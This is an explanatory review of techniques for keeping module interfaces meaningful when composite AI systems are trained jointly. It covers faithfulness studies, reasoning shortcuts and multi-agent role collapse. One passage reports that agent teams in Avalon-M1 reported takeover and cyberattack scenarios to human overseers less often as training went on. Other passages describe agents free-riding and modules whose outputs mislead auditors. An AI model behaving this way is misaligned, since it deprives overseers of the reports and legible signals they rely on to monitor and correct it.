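# Training techniques that preserve module interfaces in composite AI systems

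## What is a module interface, and how can joint training change it?

A composite AI system consists of several trained modules, each with a stated job, that pass outputs to one another to do one task. In a question-answering system, a retriever finds documents and a reader answers from them. In a robot, a vision module estimates where a cup is and a controller moves the arm to it. An interface is what one module passes to the next, together with what it is supposed to mean. The interface between the robot's two modules might be three numbers that represent the cup's position in centimetres.

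Developers often train all the modules of such a system together, based only on the quality of the final result. This usually improves the result, but it may change what the modules do, because success depends on the arm reaching the cup and not on the three numbers being correct. If the arm always stops two centimetres short, a vision module that places every cup two centimetres too far away will raise the success rate, but anyone who later reads its output will get wrong positions. Researchers have developed a few training techniques to prevent this, though they sometimes reduce performance.

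Systems built around language models are usually called compound AI systems. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) describes such a system as a function of its language models, its other components and the design that connects them. Each of the other components has its own function, output and parameters. One of the paper's examples is a research assistant for questions that combine text and pictures. An encoder turns the picture into vectors, a retriever looks up documents, an agent splits the task and calls tools, and an orchestration layer schedules the work. The wider term composite AI system also covers robots and self-driving cars, which need not contain a language model.

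An interface has a form and a meaning, and only the form is easy to enforce. A program can reject a message that has four numbers instead of three, but it can't check from the numbers alone whether they still give the position of a cup. Some interfaces have no declared meaning. An embedding, for instance, is a vector of learned numbers that a downstream module can use but a person can't interpret. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a self-driving system with both kinds of interface. Embeddings link its components, and the training signal runs back through every component. The system also produces structured descriptions of objects and road elements.

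### How the outcome signal reaches a module

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the system's output is from the desired output. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to each adjustable weight, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Joint training, also called end-to-end training, updates several modules at once using the outcome signal, which is the loss or reward computed from the system's final result.

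Take two modules in a row. The upstream module g turns an input x into a message, z = g(x), and the downstream module f turns the message into an output, y = f(z). Let u stand for the weights of g, v for the weights of f, and L for the loss on y. By the chain rule of calculus,

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂v

∂L/∂u = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂u

The second line shows how the outcome signal reaches g. It starts as the error in the output (∂L/∂y), passes through the sensitivity of f to its message (∂y/∂z), and ends as a change in the weights that produce the message (∂z/∂u). The factor ∂y/∂z is a property of f alone, so the update to g depends on f's current behavior, including its faults. Neither line contains the intended value of z. Training is coupled when the downstream module's gradient updates the upstream module in this way, and insulated when the path is cut at z.

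When the message is text, the derivative ∂y/∂z does not exist, so developers commonly use reinforcement learning instead. They sample a message, run the rest of the system, and compute a reward R from the final answer. They shift u in proportion to (R − baseline) · ∂log p(z given x)/∂u, which makes a message more probable if it was followed by a better-than-average result. Other developers leave the weights alone and search for better prompts. *ADOPT* (2025) treats the prompts of a multi-step language-model system as learnable parameters, in a setting where developers can score only the final output. These methods also leave out the intended meaning of the message.

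In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) observed that module roles reflect the designer's intention, but the designer never formally assigns them: "Nothing enforces that a specific module actually learns" its role and only that role. He also considered this a merit of the method, since every learning step aims at the final goal and none is spent on an auxiliary objective. The lack of enforcement is a problem only if someone needs the modules to keep their roles. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) measured drift from intended roles in two language-model pipelines and gave practical reasons for wanting modules to keep them, including the ability to audit a system's reasoning step by step.

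### A system with two weights

A minimal example has one weight in each module. The upstream module multiplies its input x by a to produce the message z = a·x, and the downstream module multiplies the message by b to produce the output y = b·z. The input x is 1, both weights start at 1, the target output is 2, and the loss is (y − 2)². The intended message is z = 1. For instance, z could represent the distance to an object one metre away, and y the motor command for reaching it. At the start, z is correct and the error is entirely due to b.

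The gradients are 2(ab − 2)·b for a and 2(ab − 2)·a for b. Both equal −2 at the start, so the first step of joint training, with a step size of 0.1, moves both weights to 1.2 and the output to 1.44. Because the weights start equal, they get equal updates and increase until their product is 2, when each is √2, or about 1.41. The motor command is then correct, but the upstream module outputs 1.41 metres for an object that is one metre away.

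Every pair of weights whose product is 2 has zero loss, and the starting point determines which pair training reaches. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) treats the same two-weight problem and shows that a² − b² stays constant during training if the steps are very small. By this formula, if b starts at 3 instead of 1, the output begins too large and training ends near a = 0.69 and b = 2.91. The upstream module starts out correct in both cases, but it learns to overstate the distance when b starts at 1 and to understate it when b starts at 3. Among positive starting values of b, only 2 leaves z unchanged, because the loss is then already zero.

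Four ways of training the system from a = b = 1 give these end points:

| Training | a | b | Message z (intended: 1) | Output y (target: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Gradient into a blocked | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| b frozen at 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b frozen at 1, penalty (z − 1)² | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Blocking the gradient into a leaves b to make the whole correction. The output is as good as under joint training, and the message z keeps its meaning. Freezing b instead puts all the change on z, which doubles. This arrangement is common. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), most work that trains a single module in deep research systems, which search for sources and write up answers, trains the query planner and leaves components such as retrieval unchanged. The survey also warns that training one module may not be enough when the frozen ones have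 serious flaws. In the two-weight system, training a alone is enough to correct the output, but only because z changes to compensate for the flaw in b.

A penalty on the message pulls it back toward its intended value of 1. With b frozen at 1 and a term λ(z − 1)² added to the loss, training minimizes (a − 2)² + λ(a − 1)², which gives a = (2 + λ)/(1 + λ). The message then misses its intended value by 1/(1 + λ) and the output misses its target by λ/(1 + λ), so the two errors always add up to 1. Setting λ = 1 splits the error evenly, while λ = 9 brings both the message and the output to 1.1. If b could also learn, a = 1 and b = 2 would make both terms zero, so the tradeoff comes from penalizing the message while keeping the downstream module fixed.

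The example makes all of these methods look better than they would in practice, because the designer knows the right value of z. Finding that value requires measurement for a real vision module and judgement for a message in English.

### Why interfaces matter for oversight

Interfaces are often the only places where a supervisor can see what an AI system is doing between input and output. Eric Drexler built a theory of AI safety partly on this fact in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that deep learning produces opaque modules, and may continue to, but that people can still understand a system made of them at a higher level. Developers can choose what information enters each module and what objective trains it, and they can monitor what flows between modules. Part of this argument holds even if the messages are unreadable, because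 a module cannot pass on information it does not have.

Joint training affects these controls to different degrees. Monitoring is useful only while messages keep their meaning, and a supervisor who reads "1.41 metres" in the example above will believe something false. Restricting a module's inputs is more robust, but Drexler's condition is that the information be absent in training as well as in use. Under joint training, the outcome signal carries information about the right answers and the downstream module's faults into the upstream module's weights.

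Drexler acknowledged that end-to-end training, together with reinforcement learning, tends to produce black boxes. Their parts may differ in architecture, with one kind of network for images and another for sequences, but they do not correspond to distinct tasks. If the method scaled to very broad systems, developers might not be able to identify, separate or intensively test the functions of components. He still expected broad systems to consist of focused components, because a general system would have to converse, drive and do research, and he thought it implausible that one training process could do best at all of them. He also expected modules that learn a subject in depth to be more robust. For example, a model of roads that learns only from driving may have no examples of a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common on playgrounds.

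In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah restated the point that clearly defined channels make the system transparent to overseers even if each service is opaque, but he disputed the forecast. He wrote that end-to-end learning had already beaten structured approaches in computer vision and language processing, and that robotics seemed to be following. He expected a unified agent to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once anyone could build it. If he is right, developers will keep good interfaces only where they accept worse performance or where someone finds a way to preserve them with little loss of performance.

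After the release of GPT-4, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialized systems for specialized services, whereas a single language model can translate, summarize and write code. This significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that unified systems would be too complex. He still thought that the overall model fitted, because developers adapt general models to particular roles through further training and prompts, and because applications that chain several models together were becoming more common.

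The concession matters more for interfaces than Drexler suggested. In 2019 he could say that a module would reliably lack abilities far from its task, such as theorem-proving in a vision system. Today neighbouring modules may begin as copies of one general model, as the query writer and the reader do in one of the pipelines that Cao and colleagues trained, and each can then do much of the other's work. Training and prompts have to keep such a module to its job, because lack of ability no longer does.

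Developers remain divided over how much structure to keep. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, though he has a commercial interest in that view. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) argues for training several language-model agents together because agents trained independently do not adapt to one another. It reports that joint training produces consistent gains over strong baselines. Even this method combines a reward for the whole system with local rewards.

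### Six techniques and two scales

Six techniques aim to keep a module at its job while the system around it learns.

- A stop-gradient boundary passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the training signal from flowing back through it.
- A frozen component keeps its weights fixed while other modules train.
- Staged training takes modules one after another, or in turns, instead of all at once.
- Intermediate supervision trains a module's output against labels for that output, such as measured cup positions, and not only against the final answer.
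- A per-module loss is a loss or reward that developers compute for one module and use to update that module.
- An interface regularizer is a penalty, like the λ(z − 1)² above, that keeps messages close to a chosen form, vocabulary or information budget.

One scale for judging these techniques is task performance, or how well the whole system does its task compared with the same modules trained jointly. The other is how narrow and auditable each module's role stays. A role is narrow if the module does only its stated job, and auditable if an outsider can check the module's output against that job.

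The second scale needs two separate measurements, module faithfulness and leakage. Module faithfulness is how closely a module's output matches the output its stated job calls for, and the drift from 1 metre to 1.41 is a loss of faithfulness. Leakage is information that an interface value carries beyond its intended meaning. Suppose the upstream module reports 1.003 metres for a red object and 1.001 for a blue one, and the downstream module has learned to read the colour from the last digit. The distance is right to within half a centimetre, so checking it with a tape measure would not reveal the leakage.

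## What happens to module roles when only the final answer is trained?

Modules that learn only from the final answer often stop doing their stated jobs, even when the system answers well. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) was an early systematic test of this. Earlier researchers had mostly inspected a few examples by eye. Subramanian and colleagues collected the correct outputs of individual modules on several hundred examples and compared them with the trained modules' outputs.

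Neural module networks answer a question by running a small program made of trained modules. A parser writes the program and an executor runs it. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is `equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`. The `find` module locates the dogs in a picture, `filter` keeps the black ones, and `count` turns each selection into a number. The sentence is true if the two numbers match.

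The interface between find and filter is a list of probabilities. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each image, and find gives each box a probability of containing a dog. The list has a clear meaning, so a person can check it by drawing boxes around the dogs.

### How the study scored faithfulness

In the image task, NLVR2, the network receives two photographs and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so parsing errors could not affect the result. Experts drew the correct boxes for each module on 536 examples. A module got credit for a box if it gave the box a probability above 0.5 and the box's overlap with a drawn box was more than half of the total area the two covered. The faithfulness score is an F1, which combines precision (the share of the module's boxes that were right) with recall (the share of the drawn boxes that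 it found). The highest possible score was 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposed no suitable box.

The text task, DROP, consists of questions about a passage that require steps such as counting, sorting or comparing. Each module distributes probability over the words of the passage, and annotators marked the correct spans for 215 questions. If a module places probability p on a correct span, that span adds −log p to the module's score, so lower is better. A module that puts all its probability on a single correct span scores 0, and one that puts a tenth of it there scores 2.3.

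### How neighbouring modules took over each other's work

The image results varied most with the design of count, the module that comes after find and filter.

| Network | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 (ceiling 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Sum-count | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Graph-count, other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Graph-count, pretrained on labelled boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
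| Graph-count, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Layer-count scored within half a point of LXMERT, a model without modules that reached 71.7%, but the outputs of Layer-count's modules were mostly wrong. Its count module receives the visual features of the boxes along with the probabilities, so it can learn to find objects itself. In one example, the find module gave meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes, and count still returned the correct number, three. The downstream module in the previous section's two-weight system could correct for an upstream error, but an expressive downstream module can learn to do the upstream module's whole job.

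The other two designs don't receive the picture as input. Sum-count adds up the probabilities and has no weights, so training corrects any counting error by adjusting find and filter. It counts poorly, since twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. Graph-count has fewer than 300 weights and learns to ignore overlapping boxes and low probabilities.

A module can also take over a neighbouring module's work if its input contains too much context. Modern language encoders give each word a vector that depends on the whole sentence. In the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" may also carry the information "red". The find module can then learn to look only for red cars, which leaves the filter module nothing to filter out. In one of the study's examples, the find module located no llamas, presumably because the vector for "llamas" also carried the information "eating"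 and the llamas in the picture were not eating. Hiding the words a module was not supposed to attend to raised faithfulness but lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

The other remedy was to pretrain the find and filter modules on labelled boxes from a different dataset, which raised faithfulness without lowering accuracy. With both remedies, the network was 2.5 points less accurate than Layer-count and scored just over half the maximum for faithfulness. The size of the gain depends on the scoring rule. When Subramanian and colleagues averaged over individual uses of a module instead of over examples, the most faithful network scored 0.55 and the other 0.39. When they stopped penalizing near misses, the scores were 0.62 and 0.25.

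On text, improving faithfulness did not reduce task performance. A network trained with labels for some programs but none for module outputs had a task F1 of 65.3 and a faithfulness score of 11.2, where lower is better. Subramanian and colleagues then added labels for the modules that find numbers and dates, which they extracted from the passages with simple rules. The faithfulness score improved to 6.5, and task F1 rose slightly, to 65.7. Modules without labels of their own also improved. For example, the score for find fell from 13.7 to 7.6.

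The text network also had a bypass, a module called extract-answer that predicts the answer directly from the passage. Whenever the parser chooses it, the other modules get no training, and the encoder that all the modules share learns to reason internally, where nobody can inspect it. In networks trained without program labels, removing the bypass improved the faithfulness score from 9.5 to 6.9 (lower is better), but task F1 fell from 63.5 to 60.8. The bypass could answer some questions that need reasoning the other modules can't express.

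Leaving out a module can have a similar effect, because the other modules have to do its work. Without a module that picks the largest number, find[touchdown] has to select only the longest touchdown instead of all of them. The evidence for this mechanism is weaker. Networks without sorting and comparison modules scored 8.4 (lower is better), which Subramanian and colleagues describe as a deterioration. That score is worse than the 6.5 of the network with labelled outputs, but better than the 11.2 of the network without labelled outputs.

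### Whether faithful modules generalize better

On images, the study found no sign that doing their stated jobs helped modules work in new combinations, though one would expect it to. In three tests, the researchers trained networks on some kinds of program and tested them on longer programs or on new combinations of modules. The more faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best.

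On text, the result was the opposite. The researchers trained networks on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested them on minimums and "less than". Labels for module outputs raised task F1 from 32.3 to 78.3. A likely reason is that picking a minimum requires the same list of numbers as picking a maximum, so it works as long as the list is correct. But the labels also gave the networks extra information, so we can't credit the whole gain to faithfulness.

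### Reasoning shortcuts

The unfaithful modules in this study had some avoidable freedom, such as a flexible neighbour or an input with too much context. Later research on neuro-symbolic systems found that a module can fail to keep its role even when the downstream module is fixed and correct. In these systems, a neural network turns an input into named concepts, and a set of logical rules derives the answer from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews cases in which the network gets the concepts wrong but the answers right, which researchers call reasoning shortcuts.

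One example is a self-driving car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop exactly when it should. In another example, a system learns to add handwritten digits from two training cases, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right.

The general argument is short. Let f\* be the correct mapping from inputs to concepts and β the rules that turn concepts into an answer. A network f gets a perfect score whenever

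β(f(x)) = β(f\*(x)) for every input x.

If β gives the same answer for two different sets of concepts, f can output one where f\* outputs the other without changing the score. The correct mapping is then only one of several that training may reach, even with unlimited data and perfect rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concluded that, in the general case, answers alone can't identify the correct concepts.

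More data still helps in some tasks. In the digit example, a training set that also included every digit added to itself would rule out all misreadings, because only one reading of 2 makes 2 + 2 equal 4. But in the driving example, even a training set with every combination of pedestrians and lights would not reveal the swap. The proof assumes that the network can learn any mapping, and it shows only that shortcuts can occur. Marconato and colleagues cite many trained systems in which they did.

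Shortcuts matter only if someone reads the concepts or uses them elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues imagine using the network that confuses pedestrians with red lights in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would drive on when people were in the road. An auditor who asked why the original car had stopped for a pedestrian would be told there was a red light.

Recent studies look for ways to predict which tasks are prone to reasoning shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. For instance, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the driving rule unchanged. In principle, a designer could look for such symmetries before training. However, *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) reports that one published symmetry measure is unstable on realistic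 benchmarks, because its results depend on how the user translates the benchmark. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) found that how developers connect the rules to the network is also critical to reducing shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025) extends the analysis to concept bottleneck models, which base their predictions on named concepts. Marconato and colleagues list many remedies, but they consider finding effective ones that don't require a lot of labelling an open problem.

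### Language-model agents that share a reward

In teams of language-model agents, the usual failure is that one agent stops contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system that solves mathematics problems with two agents. One plans and monitors the work, and the other carries out the steps. They share weights and differ only in their prompts, and every turn receives the same reward, based on the final answer.

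Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and recording how much the predictions for the next message changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the influence of the agent assigned to do the reasoning rose slightly and then fell almost to zero. This agent often left its messages blank or only summarized the planner's messages. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, was 75.0% before training and 74.4% after. An agent with no influence is clearly not doing its job, but influence is a cruder measure than faithfulness because an agent could have a great deal of influence while doing the wrong job.

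Zhang and colleagues attribute part of this to the training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns T. If a two-turn solution and a six-turn solution earn the same reward, each turn of the short one counts three times as much. Training therefore favours short exchanges, and exchanges with a lazy agent tend to be short. This argument works only for attempts that score above average, because the formula penalises short failed attempts more than long ones. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless claim that the bias also holds for failed attempts.

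Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so Zhang and colleagues also rewarded messages for their influence and trained the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work when a fresh start would help. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 52.0% to 58.4%. A single agent trained in the usual way reached 55.1%, so the two-agent system outperformed it only after the changes.

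A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists free-riding as an open problem, because an agent that outputs almost nothing gets the same credit as the rest of the team. It also describes teams in which the coordinating agent learns to send most of the work to one member. Roles can fail to develop even if the weights never change. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), an automatic search tried to improve the prompts of a planner, a critic and an executor based on whether the team succeeded, but it added text only to the executor's prompt. The team made 14 more model calls per task than a single agent and was no more successful.

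A strong downstream agent can also hide poor upstream work, much as the expressive count module did. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes a system in which one agent translates a planning problem into formal language and another repairs the translation. Once the repairs are good enough, a good translation and a poor but fixable one may receive the same reward for the final result.

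Shared weights may partly explain these failures. *Planner Matters!* (2026) compared training only the planner with training a planner and an actor jointly on shared weights. Joint training did worse on two of four task sets (48.8% success versus 68.3%, and 13.3% versus 28.9%), equally well on the third, and slightly better on the fourth. The paper attributes the losses to "role confusion", since one set of weights had to learn both long-range planning and precise actions. But in *PilotRL* (2025), a separately trained planner and executor performed 5.63% worse than a single model that learned both jobs.

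Mao and Perrault (2026) show in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* that separate weights are not enough to keep both agents working. They trained small language models to play cooperative games with one reward for the whole team. When the agents shared a single adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, their behavior became nearly identical. Private adapters allowed them to behave differently, but in one kitchen layout of the game Overcooked, one agent did all the cooking while its partner stood idle. The team's reward was high, so the problem did not show up in the reward curve.

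### Where roles survived

The same training produced real cooperation when the task required it. In another Overcooked layout, the agents could deliver a dish only by handing items to each other, and both worked. In Cleanup, a game about cleaning a river and eating apples, some agents became cleaners and others eaters, although Mao and Perrault had not assigned these roles.

Giving each role its own reward can also keep both agents improving. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a searcher that collects evidence and a generator that answers from it. When they rewarded the searcher only for correct answers, its searches improved more slowly, because a good search received no reward if the generator failed. With separate rewards, both roles improved, and average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 47.2%, compared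 with 45.6% for the best competing methods. The two roles shared one set of weights in these runs, so sharing weights does not always make roles collapse.

Some systems develop a division of labour that nobody specified. In *NeuroMAS* (2026), agents start without assigned roles and each learns a function that fits its position in the network. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents with one set of weights and one collective reward. A chief agent hires the others and writes their job descriptions. During training, the share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share of hires with a leading role in software projects rose from about 1% to 11%. These are the developers' own results, and they concern roles that the system chooses itself. They don't show whether an agent would keep to a narrow role that a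 developer had fixed in advance.

Zarov and colleagues tested whether the agents would report problems to human overseers in three scenarios. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves, but as training went on they reported less often in the scenarios about a takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. Training never rewarded reporting, and the researchers suspect this is why it declined, although their experiments did not isolate the cause.

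## Why does protecting an interface cost performance in some systems and help in others?

Subramanian and colleagues found that greater faithfulness reduced accuracy somewhat on images but not on text. Such a performance gap combines several effects, some of which can raise performance while others lower it.

Let P be the final loss of a system trained with a protected interface, and J the final loss of the same modules trained jointly. Let P\* and J\* be the losses that the two methods would reach with unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. Then

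P − J = (P\* − J\*) + [(P − P\*) − (J − J\*)]

A positive total means that protection reduces performance. The term P\* − J\* can't be negative, because any weights that protected training finds are also available to joint training. It can be positive because the interface leaves out information that the downstream module needs, or because the upstream module makes its errors where they do the most harm. The term in square brackets compares how far each method falls short of its own best result, and it can have either sign. So if a system receives the same kind of inputs in use as in training, any gain from protection must come from easier learning.

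### Information the interface leaves out

The message z = g(x) is a function of the input x, so anything a downstream module computes from the message, f(g(x)), is also a function of the input. The lowest loss the module can reach from the message is therefore never below the lowest it could reach from the input. Even a very large module can't recover information the interface dropped. In information theory, this is the data-processing inequality, I(t; z) ≤ I(t; x), where t is the correct answer and I measures how much one variable reveals about another.

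Suppose a delivery company has one module that predicts workloads and another that decides who serves each district. For each district, the interface carries the average number of customers per day and the average minutes per customer. The company can serve the district itself or pay a contractor, which costs the same as 120 minutes of the company's own work.

There are two equally common types of district. In both, half the days have 1 customer and half have 9, and half the days take 10 minutes per customer and half take 30. The message is therefore the same for both types, an average of 5 customers and 20 minutes per customer. In the first type, traffic is independent of the number of customers, and an average day takes 5 × 20 = 100 minutes. In the second, the busy days are also the slow ones, and an average day takes (1 × 10 + 9 × 30)/2 = 140 minutes.

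Since the downstream module can't distinguish between the districts, every rule it could follow results in an average of 120 minutes. With full information, it would keep the 100-minute districts and hand over the others, for an average of 110 minutes. The interface therefore adds an average of 10 minutes a day, even though every number in it is correct.

Joint training could recover those 10 minutes by changing what the second number means. If the upstream module outputs 28 minutes instead of 20 for the slower districts, the product is 140, the correct value. The 28 is also a real quantity, the average over customers instead of over days. A designer who had chosen that meaning at the start could have protected it without losing performance.

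Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021), in *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing*, analysed interfaces that carry only averages. They assumed perfect predictions, so any gap had to come from the choice of what to predict. If the downstream objective is linear in the predicted quantities, averages are enough and separate training is optimal. If the objective multiplies two predicted quantities, as in the delivery example, correlations between them can make the gap arbitrarily large. In simulations, the gap grew with the correlation between travel time and demand. They could not obtain the raw data behind any published application, so they could only argue that such correlations are plausible in practice.

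### Errors in the wrong places

When an upstream module can't be accurate on every input, its training affects where it makes errors. Training a vision module only to locate cups gives cups beyond the arm's reach as much weight as those within it. Training it on the outcome signal would shift its errors to cups the arm never touches.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) examines when the choice between separate and integrated training matters. In one example, a shop must decide how much stock to order. Under the separate approach, the shop fits a probability model of demand to past sales and then computes the best order. Under the integrated approach, it picks the model whose orders would have cost the least. The paper compares the two approaches by their regret, the extra cost relative to the best possible order.

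With n past examples, the regret is the sum of a constant, a term that shrinks like 1/√n and a term that shrinks like 1/n. The integrated approach is never worse on the first two, so it has lower regret if the model of demand is badly wrong. If the model can represent the true distribution, the first two terms are zero and the separate approach does better on the 1/n term. The separate approach can keep an advantage when the model is only slightly wrong, because it produces very large regrets less often.

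Other research on prediction and optimization fits this pattern. According to *Predict-Then-Optimize by Proxy* (2023), end-to-end training consistently outperforms separate training, especially when the upstream mapping is hard to learn. *Integrated Conditional Estimation-Optimization* (2021) cites results that favor separate training, including faster convergence when the objective and constraints are linear. A performance gap measured with a weak upstream module may therefore overstate how much protecting a strong module's interface would reduce performance.

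### How decomposition can make a system easier to test

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), both at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, argued that a system made of meaningful modules can need exponentially fewer examples than an end-to-end one. Their proof concerns validation, which means showing that a system's failure rate is below some small number ε. Testers who treat the system as a single block need on the order of 1/ε examples, because with far fewer they would probably see no failures even if the rate were 2ε.

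Modules offer a shortcut if an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. For instance, the camera and the radar might both have to miss a car that is in a dangerous position. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that each event is at most c times as likely after the earlier ones have happened as it is in general. For T events with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

P(accident) ≤ c^T · p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

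If three events each have a probability of one in a million and c is 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By the paper's formula, establishing this bound with 99% confidence would take about 23 million examples in which none of the three events occurs. Testing the system as a whole would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples.

The weak point is c, which could be in the thousands if heavy snow blinds the camera and the radar together. Measuring c directly means observing joint failures, which are too rare to count. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that c is low because cars in a dangerous position are close and therefore easy to detect. They also assume that the system almost never fails while all its modules work. Testers can count a module's failures only if its messages keep their meaning, so joint training could prevent them from using this shortcut.

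### How decomposition can make a task learnable

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved a result about learning itself in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*. In their main example, a network receives a string of d bits and must report whether the number of ones in a hidden set of d/2 positions is odd or even. Final answers give almost no sign of progress, because a learner that has found all but one of the hidden positions still does no better than chance. The missing bit reverses the answer half the time.

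Wies and colleagues added labels for intermediate steps. The network first learns whether each pair of hidden positions contains an odd or even number of ones, then combines the pairs into groups of four, and so on. Each step depends on only two earlier values, so it is easy to learn. With these labels, the number of training steps a simple recurrent network needs grows polynomially with d, whereas without them it grows exponentially, at least for gradient descent on the full distribution of inputs.

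Mistakes also accumulate slowly, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. A 64-bit puzzle has 31 steps, so if each fails once in 10,000 cases, the final answer is wrong at most 0.31% of the time.

The researchers then tested a Transformer the size of the language model BERT-base. It learned 32-bit puzzles easily with the labels, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million training steps. They also extended the theory to every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The claim that some of these problems can't be learned from answers alone depends on standard but unproven assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory.

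The theorem requires a correct label for every small step, and the number of steps grows with the problem. Wies and colleagues left open whether a few labels would bring a similar benefit. They also noted that it is still unclear which tasks need decomposition.

Later research addresses part of that question. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that applies one function T times, adding a symbol to a text at each step. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T if the learner sees only the last symbol, but grows at most logarithmically if it sees every step. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows that the number need not grow with T at all when the learner sees every step. It also shows that when the learner sees only the final answer, the number can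 grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, so for some tasks seeing the steps saves few examples.

These savings don't carry over to a chain of different modules. Joshi and colleagues point out that if each step has its own function, the number of examples needed grows linearly with the number of steps, even when every step is labeled. Training on final answers alone requires at most a logarithmic factor more examples. Labels then mainly help with computation, since they make each module an ordinary learning problem. This benefit can be large, because learning from final answers can be computationally hard even when the repeated function is a simple linear classifier (*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, 2026).

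A whole system can also be easier to learn than its parts. Encrypting files and decrypting them are each hard to learn, but a system that does both just returns the file unchanged, which is easy to learn. Hanneke and colleagues mention an artificial extreme case in which a two-step task can be learned without examples, while a single step is impossible to learn even with labels.

### The case for joint training

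Designers have to choose an interface before they know how the system will fail, and they may choose badly, as the delivery company did. Joint training can correct the choice. It also needs no labels for intermediate outputs, an advantage that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledged.

Improving one module separately can make the whole system worse, even after developers retrain the modules downstream of it. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes such cases as "self-defeating improvements". For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would ruin a downstream module that identifies breeds. The paper also reports such failures in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

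*Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, goes further and argues that some robot abilities depend on joint training. It describes performing new tasks without practice, combining skills and staying coherent over long tasks as "difficult to obtain by strengthening any one component in isolation". It argues that a controller that can't predict the future can take little account of consequences, while a video predictor without reasoning is hard to steer towards a goal.

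In the Pelican system, a vision-language model reads the scene and writes out its reasoning. A learned projection condenses that reasoning into a single vector, which a generator uses to produce a video of the expected future and the robot's movements. The losses for text, video and movement all flow back through the vector. A person can read the reasoning, but the vector that guides the movements has no declared meaning.

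Pelican-Unify's results are strong, but they don't isolate the effect of joint training. It came first on WorldArena, a benchmark for video prediction, and second on the robot benchmark RoboTwin, with a success rate of 93.5%. Its rivals differ in architecture and training data as well as in how tightly they couple their parts. The closest to a controlled comparison is with Qwen3-VL-4B, the model it was built from. Pelican-Unify averaged 64.7 across eight vision-language benchmarks, compared with 58.2 for Qwen3-VL-4B, and almost all of the gain came from two of them. But Pelican-Unify was also trained on additional data, including robot data, which could explain the gain without any coupling.

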